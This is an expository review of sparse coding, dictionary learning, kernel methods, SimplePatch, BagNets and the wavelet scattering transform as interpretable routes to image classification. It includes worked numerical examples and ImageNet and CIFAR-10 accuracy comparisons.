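# Sparse coding, dictionary learning and kernel methods as interpretable alternatives to deep networks

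## Background: representations, sparse codes, wavelets and kernels

Sparse coding approximates a signal, such as a small piece of an image, by adding up a few patterns from a larger set. Dictionary learning finds a good set of patterns from examples. Kernel methods predict the label of a new input from its similarity to inputs with known labels. Partly to understand deep neural networks better, researchers have combined these techniques, often with wavelets (short oscillating filters from signal processing), into models that perform the same tasks. If a model made of well-understood parts classifies images about as accurately as a deep network, it may help explain why the deep network works, and any remaining gap in accuracy indicates what the well-understood parts leave out.

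### What a deep network computes

A deep network is a chain of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, ρ(a) = max(a, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a layer with zero biases receives (3, 1) and computes the sums 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 3 = −2. The rectifier turns these into (2, 0), which the next layer receives. Without the nonlinear function, a single layer could replace any number of layers. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, each sum covers only a small window of the image, and the layer applies the same weights, called a filter, at every position.

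The list of numbers that enters the last layer is the network's representation of the input. The last layer is a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the representation's entries and predicts the class with the highest score. A linear classifier on raw pixels does poorly on photographs, partly because moving an object by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value. The earlier layers therefore have to turn the pixels into a representation from which weighted sums can separate the classes.

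Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the scores match the correct labels on some training examples. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule, from the last layer back to the first, to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An optimisation algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on new examples. This procedure fits the representation and the classifier together, and adapting the representation to the task is called feature learning.

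If the representation stays fixed and only the linear classifier is fitted, the usual loss functions are convex, so they have no poor local minima, and much about the result can be analysed with classical statistics. Fitting all the layers at once loses this convexity. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, attribute the difficulty of analysing deep networks to the complexity of their architecture. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, attribute it to the combination of high-dimensional images, strongly nonlinear models and very many parameters. They also note that deep networks learn from images with far fewer examples than the curse of dimensionality would suggest, since the number needed to cover a space generally grows exponentially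 with its dimension. Images must have some structure that makes this possible, but it is hard to identify from the trained weights.

### Sparse codes and dictionaries

A dictionary is a set of vectors, called atoms, whose weighted sums approximate signals. Take the signal (1, 1) and three atoms of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Two exact ways to write the signal are:

- 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with weights (1, 1, 0);
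- √2 × (1, 1)/√2, with weights (0, 0, √2).

The first way uses two nonzero weights and the second uses one, so the second is the sparser code. Since there are three atoms in a two-dimensional space, infinitely many other combinations also work, and requiring sparsity singles one out.

Finding the code with the fewest nonzero weights is hard in general. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, explain that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for all cases is known, and that beyond about 30 variables one has to approximate. The usual substitute for the count of nonzero weights is the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example it equals 2 for the first code and about 1.41 for the second, so it ranks them in the same order as the count does. Sparse coding with this penalty means finding the weights α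 that minimise

½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where x is the signal, the columns of D are the atoms, and the positive number λ sets how much reconstruction error is acceptable in exchange for smaller weights. This problem is convex. With λ = 0.1, the solution for the signal (1, 1) puts a weight of 1.31 on the third atom and zero on the other two. It selects the right atom but shrinks the weight by λ, so the reconstruction is (0.93, 0.93) and slightly too dim.

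When the atoms are orthogonal, soft thresholding gives the solution. It takes the inner product of the signal with each atom, moves it toward zero by λ, and sets it to zero if it would cross. With λ = 0.5, the values 2, −0.3 and 0.7 become 1.5, 0 and 0.2. If the weights must also be nonnegative, the formula becomes max(β − λ, 0), where β is the inner product. As Zarka and colleagues point out, this is a rectifier with a bias of −λ. One layer of a deep network is therefore nearly the same operation as one step of sparse coding, and algorithms that compute sparse codes inside networks rely on this similarity.

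### Wavelets

Dictionaries can also come from mathematics instead of data. A wavelet is a short filter whose entries oscillate around zero and add up to zero. The oldest dates from 1910 and is due to Alfréd Haar; its simplest discrete version is the pair (−1, +1). Sliding this filter along a row of pixels means subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. For a row with an edge in the middle, the calculation looks like this:

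| | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixel brightness | 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6 |
| Output of (−1, +1) | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| Output of (−1, −1, +1, +1)/2 | 2, 4, 2 |

The output is zero in uniform regions, because the filter's entries sum to zero, and 4 at the edge. The stretched filter in the last row responds to the same edge over a wider neighbourhood. On a two-dimensional image, a horizontal (−1, +1) filter gives a nonzero output at a vertical edge and zero along a horizontal one. Rotating the filter by 90 degrees reverses this.

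A wavelet family consists of copies of one "mother" filter ψ at several positions, scales and orientations. In the notation of Zarka and colleagues, the copy at scale j and angle θ is

ψⱼ,θ(u) = 2⁻²ʲ ψ(2⁻ʲ r₋θ u)

where u is a position in the image and r₋θ is a rotation. Each increase of j by one doubles the filter's width, and the factor in front keeps its overall strength constant. Mairal and colleagues describe why such families suit sparse coding: a few wavelets are enough to approximate a signal that is smooth in a suitable sense. In the table above, only one of the five outputs of the narrow filter is nonzero.

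Wavelet outputs can change a lot when an image barely changes, which is a weakness in a representation for classification. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, and two of the five numbers are completely different. The scattering transform reduces this sensitivity by averaging.

### Kernels

A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their features. If the features of a number x are (1, x, x²), the kernel is k(x, y) = 1 + xy + x²y².

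Suppose there are three training points, −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1. No linear classifier on x alone can separate the two labels, because the point labelled 0 lies between the other two. Kernel regression starts from the Gram matrix, the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points:

| k | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

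The prediction for a new point x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, f(x) = a₁k(−1, x) + a₂k(0, x) + a₃k(1, x). Requiring f to reproduce the three labels gives three linear equations, whose coefficients are the rows of the Gram matrix:

- 3a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0
- a₁ + a₂ + 3a₃ = 1

The solution is a₁ = ½, a₂ = −1 and a₃ = ½, which gives f(x) = x². For the new point 2, the similarities are 3, 1 and 7, so the prediction is 1.5 − 1 + 3.5 = 4. Practitioners usually add a small constant to the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which makes predictions more stable but means the function no longer fits the training labels exactly.

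The calculation used the features only through the values of k, so the list of features can be infinitely long if k has a formula. This is how kernels can describe certain networks whose width goes to infinity. Training is also transparent, since the weights come from solving a linear system. But if the kernel is fixed in advance, the model doesn't learn features, because the data determine a₁, a₂ and a₃ without changing how similarity is measured.

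Kernel regression also takes a lot of memory and computation. The Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images and 1.44 trillion for 1.2 million images, and the time to solve the regression directly grows with the cube of the number of images. As of 2021, Thiry and colleagues knew of no test of the strongest image kernels on ImageNet, the larger of the two standard photograph collections described below.

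### From sparse coding to AlexNet

Signal processing long relied on fixed dictionaries such as wavelets. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* described a dictionary learned from natural images. They cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten landscape photographs and adjusted 192 atoms to minimise a reconstruction error plus a sparseness penalty. Three choices of penalty, including ℓ1, gave similar results. After about 400,000 patches, most atoms had become small, oriented patterns at different scales, much like wavelets and the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Over the following years, as Mairal and colleagues recount, learned dictionaries spread to image restoration and then to recognition. Related ideas shaped the first ImageNet competitions. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition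 Challenge* (2014), the winners in 2010 and 2011 encoded hand-designed descriptions of local image regions and trained classifiers called support vector machines on the codes, with error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and by the next year the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional networks.

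### Benchmarks and reference networks

Three datasets appear often in this literature. MNIST contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small colour training images in 10 classes. The competition version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

ImageNet results are reported as top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose labelled class is the model's first guess, or top-5 accuracy, the share whose labelled class is among its first five guesses. The organisers adopted the top-5 measure because each image has only one label but may show several objects. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a model that names both should not lose credit. The competition error rates above are top-5 errors.

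AlexNet and ResNet are the usual points of comparison. ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an error of about 5% for a trained human. Competition entries often averaged several networks, so single networks score lower. Zarka and colleagues report top-5 accuracies of 79.1% for a standard AlexNet and 94.1% for ResNet-152, the 152-layer version. *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes pretrained vision models, gives top-1 figures for the standard downloadable copies.

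Current models are far ahead of both. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) name EVA-02 as the best-performing model on ImageNet and report a top-1 accuracy of 90.1% on 31,250 of the validation images. *ViT-5* (2026) offers a fairer comparison for models that use no outside data. Its largest network reached 86.0% after training from scratch on ImageNet alone. Other results come from fitting only a linear classifier to the frozen representation of a network trained on much larger collections. On this test, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% for a network with 6.7 billion parameters trained on unlabeled images.

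| Model | Training | ImageNet top-1 | CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | All layers, on each dataset | 56.5% | 89.1% | *MAPS*; Thiry and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | All layers, on ImageNet | 69.8% | – | *MAPS* |
| ResNet-50 | All layers, on ImageNet | 76.1% | – | *MAPS* |
| ViT-5 (largest) | All layers, on ImageNet | 86.0% | – | *ViT-5* |
| DINOv3 | Linear classifier on a frozen representation | 88.4% | 99.6% | *DINOv3* |

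Small differences in accuracy among the best ImageNet models mean little. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of the remaining mistakes, reported that the largest models already exceeded 90% accuracy. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 31,250 images and found that the original label was not among the corrected ones for about 14% of them. Accuracy on MNIST is even closer to its ceiling. In *Task Matrices* (2025), a current vision network reached 98.7% with a linear classifier and 99.5% after all its layers were trained further, so a high MNIST score is weak evidence that a method would work on photographs.

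### Three meanings of "interpretable"

The word "interpretable" covers several properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

In one sense, a model is interpretable if every operation in it has a known mathematical purpose. Zarka and colleagues have this sense in mind when they describe their model as a cascade of "well understood mathematical operators". They contrast it with an earlier design that placed three small learned layers between a scattering transform and the classifier. That design matched AlexNet's accuracy, but they object that nobody can explain mathematically what the three layers do.

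Another sense concerns theorems that bound a model's behaviour. For sparse codes, one such theorem uses the coherence μ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute inner product between two atoms. If the sparsest code has s nonzero weights and sμ is below ½, then the ℓ1 penalty selects the same atoms as the sparsest code. The three-atom dictionary above fails this test because s is 1 and μ is about 0.71. The ℓ1 penalty still picked the right atom, which can happen because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Theorems about trained models often have the same limitation, so it matters whether a given model meets their assumptions.

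Finally, a person may be able to look at a model's parts and describe them. The atoms that Olshausen and Field learned are interpretable in this sense, since most of them look like short pieces of edge. Kernel regression has an exact solution but is hard to interpret this way, because it fits one number per training image for each class, or 500,000 numbers for CIFAR-10. AlexNet is partly interpretable, since many filters in its first layer resemble oriented edges, but its later layers are much harder to describe.

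## A dictionary of image patches and a linear classifier

The image classifiers that AlexNet displaced in 2012 computed descriptions of many small regions of an image, compared each description with a dictionary, added up the results and passed them to a linear classifier. Researchers later returned to this design with a simpler dictionary, made of random patches from the training images, to measure how accurate a classifier can be without learning its representation from labels.

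### Image classification before 2012

Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues describe the standard design of the time, the bag of visual words, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*. It starts from descriptors, short lists of numbers computed at many places in the image. SIFT, a common descriptor, uses 128 numbers to record how brightness changes around a point. The k-means clustering algorithm groups descriptors from many images in advance, and the centres of the groups serve as a dictionary of "visual words". Each descriptor in a new image counts as one occurrence of the nearest word. Pooling, the last step before the classifier, adds up or averages these counts over the image to give a histogram.

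The histogram loses the positions of the descriptors and their distances from the words. Spatial pyramids recover some of the position information by computing a separate histogram for each of several parts of the image. Sparse coding keeps more detail because it represents each descriptor with several atoms instead of a single word.

Fisher vectors keep detail in another way. Instead of cluster centres, the dictionary is a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to many descriptors, in which Gaussian k has a weight wₖ, a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each coordinate. For an image with descriptors x₁ to x_T, each Gaussian contributes two sets of numbers to the representation:

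- mean part: (1 / T√wₖ) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ
- variance part: (1 / T√(2wₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(k) [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

Here γₜ(k) is the probability that descriptor t came from Gaussian k. Suppose descriptors are single numbers and the dictionary has one Gaussian, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. If one image has descriptors 4 and 6 and another has 8 and 8, their histograms are the same, because all four descriptors belong to the only word. Their Fisher vectors are (0, −0.53) and (1.5, 0.88). A Fisher vector measures how an image's descriptors deviate from those of a typical image.

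With 256 Gaussians and two kinds of descriptor, each image's vector has about 65,000 entries, and the ImageNet training set takes up 310 gigabytes. Sánchez and colleagues compressed the vectors with further dictionaries. They split each vector into groups of eight numbers and stored, for each group, only the index of the nearest of 256 typical groups. This cut storage to 1/32 and barely lowered accuracy. On the 2010 edition of ImageNet, a linear classifier on the compressed vectors reached 72.0% top-5 accuracy, or 73.1% with milder compression. The winner of that year's competition, a combination of six systems, had reached 71.8%.

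The method's best result is 74.3%, reported by Sánchez and Perronnin (2011) in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*. They represented each image with about a million entries and found that longer representations help more as the training set grows. The deep network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton then reached 83.0% on the same test. Part of its advantage may come from extra training images, made by cropping and relighting, that the Fisher vector experiments did not use.

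### Coates and Ng: encoding matters more than training

SIFT was designed by hand, but around 2010 many researchers were studying how to learn a dictionary directly from pixels. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared several ways of doing this on CIFAR-10, holding everything else constant. They cut random 6 × 6 patches from the training images, normalized each patch's brightness and contrast, and whitened the patches. They then learned 1,600 atoms without using the labels, computed features at every position of an image, summed the features over the four quadrants and trained a linear classifier.

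Whitening corrects for the fact that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so that overall brightness dominates the distance between two raw patches. It rescales the patches until all directions have about the same variance. If the patches have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, whitening replaces a patch p with W(p − μ), where

W = (λI + Σ)^(−1/2)

In two-pixel patches with mean zero, pixel variance 1 and covariance 0.8, the direction (1, 1), in which both pixels brighten together, has variance 1.8, and the direction (1, −1), a tiny edge, has variance 0.2. The patches (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie at distance 1.41 from the mean before whitening. After whitening with λ = 0, the distances are 1.05 and 3.16, so the edge patch is three times as far from the mean as the brightness patch. A positive λ limits this magnification in directions with almost no variance, where noise would otherwise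 dominate. Whitening proved crucial for the clustering methods, which handle correlated pixels badly.

Coates and colleagues reached 68.6% accuracy with plain k-means, where the nearest atom gets a 1 and every other atom a 0. They then changed only the encoding, to a "triangle" version in which an atom's feature is the average distance from the patch to all atoms minus the distance to this one, or zero if that is negative. For three atoms at distances 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, so the features are 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and 0. This raised accuracy to 77.9%, above two more elaborate learning methods (73.4% and 72.4%), and using 4,000 atoms raised it to 79.6%. Computing features at every second position instead of every position lowered accuracy by at least three points, a difference about as large as that from changing the learning algorithm.

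*The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) followed this up by testing combinations of many ways to build a dictionary and several ways to encode. The soft-threshold encoder takes a patch's inner product with each atom and its negative, subtracts a constant threshold, and sets negative results to zero. The one-atom code keeps only the atom with the largest inner product. The table shows results for some of the combinations, as percent accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 training images.

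| Source of the 1,600 atoms | One-atom code | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Clustering | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Dictionary learning with ℓ1 penalty | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Replacing the one-atom code with the soft threshold adds 7.4 to 8.0 points in every row, while replacing random patches with a trained dictionary adds at most 2.1 points in any column. On the official test images, random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1%, and sparse coding for both the dictionary and the codes reached 78.8%. A dictionary of 6,000 atoms learned by clustering reached 81.5%, the best result on CIFAR-10 at the time. Stacking more layers of the same kind added little, and Coates and Ng report 82.0% for a multi-layer version in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*.

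Coates and Ng attribute the result to the dictionary's size. If there are many more atoms than pixel values in a patch, the atoms only have to cover the region where real patches lie roughly enough that any new patch is close to one of them. Random patches do this automatically, because more of them come from where patches are common. Coates and Ng expect training to matter more for small dictionaries, where the atoms have to be placed carefully.

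The soft threshold performs worse than sparse coding when labels are scarce. On Caltech 101, a photograph collection, random atoms gave 72.6% accuracy with sparse coding and 64.3% with the soft threshold, using 30 training images per class. On CIFAR-10 the two encoders performed equally well with the full training set, but sparse coding was clearly better with few labelled images. The optimisation in sparse coding therefore helps in a way that a single thresholding step does not, though a large labelled dataset can make up for the difference.

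### SimplePatch

Nearly a decade later, kernel methods for images approached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thiry and colleagues suspected that much of this accuracy came from an inconspicuous preprocessing step that used whitened patches from the training set. To test this, they built SimplePatch, a model that contains little else. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows.

1. Draw patches of 6 × 6 pixels uniformly at random from the training images, between 2,000 and 60,000 of them. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 108 numbers.
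2. Whiten the patches and use them as atoms, together with their negatives, so that reversing the contrast of a pattern doesn't take it out of the dictionary.
3. Cut a new image into all its overlapping patches (729 for a 32 × 32 image), whiten them and compute the distance from each to every atom.
4. For each patch, write a 1 for its Q nearest atoms and a 0 for the rest. Q is 0.4 times the size of the dictionary, so this code is not sparse.
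5. For each atom, add up the ones over overlapping squares of 5 × 5 neighbouring positions.
6. Standardise the sums and feed them to a linear classifier.

Only the classifier uses the labels. Step 3 can also be written as an ordinary convolutional layer. The squared distance between a whitened patch Wp and a whitened atom Wd is ‖Wp‖² − 2⟨p, WᵀWd⟩ + ‖Wd‖². Since ‖Wp‖² is the same for all atoms, it doesn't affect their ranking, and the remaining terms are a weighted sum of the patch's pixels plus a bias.

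Let Φ(x)_{d,j} be the sum that step 5 produces for atom d and square j of image x. The kernel is the inner product of two such representations:

K(x, y) = Σⱼ Σ_d Φ(x)_{d,j} Φ(y)_{d,j}

The kernel value is the number of atoms near both patches in a pair, summed over all pairs that take one patch from x and one from y in the same square. Suppose there are four atoms and one square with two patches. In x, the patches have the nearest atoms {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so Φ(x) = (1, 2, 1, 0). In y, they have {2, 3} and {3, 4}, so Φ(y) = (0, 1, 2, 1). The kernel value is 2 + 2 = 4, and counting shared atoms pair by pair also gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4.

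Thiry and colleagues train the classifier directly on Φ with small batches of images and never compute the Gram matrix, so the method can handle ImageNet. To save memory, they also write the classifier's weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. The class scores remain linear in the representation, but fitting a product of matrices isn't a convex problem, so the convexity argument for linear classifiers no longer strictly applies to the training.

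### What the training images contribute

With 60,000 patches, SimplePatch reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 86.9% when a smooth function of distance replaced the zeros and ones. Thiry and colleagues report that Recht and colleagues obtained 85.6% in 2019 with 200,000 random patches, and that SimplePatch reached the same accuracy with 10,000. A nonlinear classifier with one hidden layer raised SimplePatch's accuracy to 88.5%, just short of AlexNet's 89.1%. The best fixed-wavelet representation in their comparison reached 82.2%.

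They then replaced the patches with Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell to 78.6%. The table compares this result with their figures for a convolutional kernel network and two kernels of infinitely wide networks, with and without the step that depends on the training images (whitening for the five-layer kernel, patch extraction for the others).

| Kernel | Layers | Without the training images | With them |
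|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePatch | 1 | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Convolutional kernel network | 2 | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 5 | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 8 | 82.2% | 88.9% |

Using patches from the training images raises accuracy by 5.1 to 8.1 percentage points in each row of the table, and one layer with these patches is more accurate than eight layers without them. Thiry and colleagues conclude that kernel methods for vision owe their success to this step. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because cutting images into patches, encoding them and pooling is enough to classify 78.6% of the images correctly even when the dictionary is pure noise. Replacing the noise with real patches adds 8.1 points, which is most of the 10.5-point gap between the noise version and AlexNet.

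When the researchers used the labels to train 2,048 atoms together with the classifier, accuracy differed by only 0.1 points from the accuracy with random patches. When they took the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The useful information in the patches therefore seems to be about small pieces of photographs in general, with very little that is specific to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

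ImageNet is much harder for the method. With images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and 2,048 patches, its top-1 accuracy was 33.2%. Images of 128 × 128 pixels with 12 × 12 patches gave the best result for a linear classifier, with 36.0% top-1 and 57.6% top-5 accuracy. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 39.4% top-1 accuracy on the smaller images. Fixed wavelets had reached 26.1%, and a convolutional network with random weights 18.9%.

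Thiry and colleagues present this as the best result without representation learning, but the 2011 Fisher vectors reached 74.3%, also without training on labels before the linear classifier. The two figures come from different editions of ImageNet, which Thiry and colleagues regard as comparable. Fisher vectors used hand-designed descriptors and a far longer representation, while limited computing resources restricted SimplePatch to shrunken images and few atoms. These experiments do not show how much of the gap would close with more atoms and full-size images.

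### Why a few thousand patches are enough

Nearest neighbours normally become uninformative in spaces with many dimensions, because all points are at similar distances. A 12 × 12 colour patch has 432 dimensions, yet the larger patches worked well on the larger images. Thiry and colleagues take this as a hint that real patches fill only a small part of the space, and they tested this idea in two ways.

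The variances of the patches along their principal directions shrink roughly exponentially. Before whitening, far fewer directions than there are pixel values account for 95% of the total variance. However, this measure can only detect flat structure. Points on a circle need two directions even though the circle is one-dimensional. Whitening also spreads the variance more evenly by design.

They therefore also estimated the intrinsic dimension from distances. Let τₖ be the distance from a patch to its k-th nearest neighbour. On a d-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r to the power d, so τ_K/τₖ is about (K/k)^(1/d). Its logarithm is (1/d) log(K/k). Since log(K/k) averages about 1 over all k below K, the average logarithm of the distance ratios is about 1/d, and its inverse estimates d:

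d ≈ [ (1/(K−1)) Σₖ log(τ_K/τₖ) ]⁻¹

The estimated dimension of whitened patches was about 10% of the number of pixel values, or roughly 11 for a 6 × 6 patch. This fits the explanation of Coates and Ng, since atoms can cover an 11-dimensional set far more easily than a 108-dimensional space. The estimate is rough because each neighbourhood contained 4,000 of the dictionary's 16,000 patches, and the formula assumes that points are evenly spread.

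### BagNets: evidence from small patches

SimplePatch shows how well a classifier can do with patches and no learned encoder. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, kept the pooling and the linear classifier but learned the encoder with a deep network. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, so each output of the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image. They trained versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide on images of 224 × 224 pixels.

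The network turns each patch pᵢ into a vector h(pᵢ) of 2,048 numbers. The score of class c is

s_c = (1/n) Σᵢ w_c · h(pᵢ)

where w_c is the weight vector for the class and n the number of patches. Because both the average and the classifier are linear, one can compute w_c · h(pᵢ) for every patch first and average afterwards. The result is a map of the image that gives each patch's exact contribution to the score. Shuffling the vectors h(pᵢ) leaves the score unchanged. A picture of five separate wheels could therefore score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

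| Model | Parts fitted to the labels | ImageNet top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimplePatch | Linear classifier | 57.6% |
| SimplePatch with a hidden layer | Two-layer classifier | 62.1% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | All layers | 70.0% |
| Fisher vectors (2010 edition) | Linear classifier | 74.3% |
| AlexNet | All layers | 79.1% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | All layers | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | All layers | 87.6% |
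| ResNet-152 | All layers | 94.1% |

Thiry and colleagues call their hidden-layer model competitive with the 9-pixel BagNet. But 6 pixels of a 64-pixel image span about as much of the scene as 21 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so the 17-pixel BagNet is the closer match. It scores 18 points higher than their model, although its patches also contain finer detail. A learned encoder thus adds a great deal on ImageNet even when it receives only small patches.

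A BagNet's maps make some mistakes easy to understand. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text on the cover was the main evidence for book jackets, so the model also mistook lettering on clothing for a book. It classified a photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", an apple, because of pieces of green cucumber in the picture. A user can find such shortcuts without any approximate explanation method. The maps do not explain why h assigns a high value to fingers, since h is a network of about 50 layers. Brendel and Bethge therefore claim interpretability only for the way the model combines evidence from patches.

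Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. In one experiment, they hid several separated patches of an image, both one at a time and all together. For a BagNet, the individual changes in the score add up exactly to the joint change if the patches are far enough apart. For VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014, the individual changes nearly added up to the joint change when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also kept a top-5 accuracy of 79.4%, down from 90.1%, on images with their overall layout scrambled but their local textures preserved.

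Another experiment used maps from the 17-pixel BagNet to choose which parts of an image to hide from ResNet-50. Hiding the 100 most important squares of 8 × 8 pixels reduced ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. Squares selected with DeepLIFT, the best of four standard explanation methods in the test, reduced it only to 0.38, even though DeepLIFT uses ResNet-50's internal workings. Deeper, more accurate networks were less similar to BagNets. They had stronger interactions between distant parts of an image, and hiding small patches affected them less.

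## The scattering transform: a network of fixed wavelets

SimplePatch builds its representation without labels but takes its filters from training images, whereas the scattering transform uses filters defined by a formula. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) defined the transform as a cascade of wavelet filters, modulus operations and averages. The cascade is laid out like a convolutional network, and because every filter is known in advance, one can prove how the representation changes when an object moves or bends.

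### Building the transform

When an image moves, the outputs of a wavelet filter move with it. Averaging the outputs over a neighbourhood would make their exact position irrelevant, but a wavelet's entries sum to zero, so the average is zero or close to it. For example, the filter (−1, +1) turns the row 2, 2, 6, 6, 2, 2, which contains a bright bar, into 0, 4, 0, −4, 0, and the two edges of the bar cancel. The scattering transform therefore takes absolute values before averaging. This gives 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, with an average of 1.6, which stays the same if the bar moves one pixel to the right.

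Bruna and Mallat (2012) used Morlet wavelets for images in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*. A Morlet wavelet is a pair of filters, a cosine wave and a sine wave that both fade out under a bell curve, written as one complex-valued filter. If the two filters output a and b, the modulus is √(a² + b²). As the pair slides across a striped region, a and b swing between positive and negative values, but the modulus stays nearly constant. The modulus thus measures how strongly the image oscillates at a given scale and orientation, regardless of the stripes' exact position.

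Bruna and Mallat require an operation that gives the same result whether one deforms a signal before or after applying it, preserves the signal's norm and never increases the distance between two signals. Under a mild smoothness condition, only the modulus meets these requirements, up to a constant factor of absolute value 1.

Let ⋆ stand for sliding a filter over an image (convolution), and let φ_J be a bell-shaped averaging filter about 2ᴶ pixels wide. The coefficients of order 0 are a blurred copy of the image x, and those of order 1 are blurred moduli:

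S₀x(u) = (x ⋆ φ_J)(2ᴶu)

S₁x(j₁, θ₁, u) = (|x ⋆ ψ_{j₁,θ₁}| ⋆ φ_J)(2ᴶu)

The factor 2ᴶ means the transform keeps one value every 2ᴶ pixels. The first-order coefficients carry about the same information as SIFT, the hand-designed descriptor used to build Fisher vectors.

Blurring loses detail. The table compares a row of pixels that brightens gradually with one that has a sharp edge. The first filter is (−1, +1) and the second is (−1, −1, +1, +1)/2.

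| | Gradual change | Sharp edge |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel brightness | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Order 0 (average brightness) | 4 | 4.4 |
| Modulus after the first filter | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Order 1 (average) | 1 | 1 |
| Modulus after the second filter | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 |
| Order 2 (average) | 0 | 3.2 |

Both rows have the same order-1 coefficient, because averaging removes the difference between one large response and many small ones. To recover the difference, the transform filters the modulus again with a wider wavelet, takes the modulus a second time and only then averages:

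S₂x(j₁, θ₁, j₂, θ₂, u) = (||x ⋆ ψ_{j₁,θ₁}| ⋆ ψ_{j₂,θ₂}| ⋆ φ_J)(2ᴶu), with j₁ < j₂

The second layer also detects interference between similar frequencies. If a pattern mixes stripes of 100 and 90 cycles per row, the modulus rises and falls 10 times per row, like the beats between two musical notes slightly out of tune. A second-layer wavelet tuned to 10 cycles responds to this variation.

The condition j₁ < j₂ saves a lot of computation. The modulus varies more slowly than the wavelet output it comes from, so filtering it with a wavelet of the same or a smaller scale gives almost nothing. With J scales and L angles, there are 1 channel of order 0 and JL channels of order 1. In order 2 there are J(J−1)/2 pairs of increasing scales, each with L² pairs of angles. The total is

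1 + JL + J(J−1)L²/2

For J = 3 and L = 8, the transform produces 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 channels. A grey 32 × 32 image keeps 4 × 4 positions per channel, so its representation has 3,472 numbers, more than three times the number of pixels. Colour images need three times as many channels because the transform treats each colour separately.

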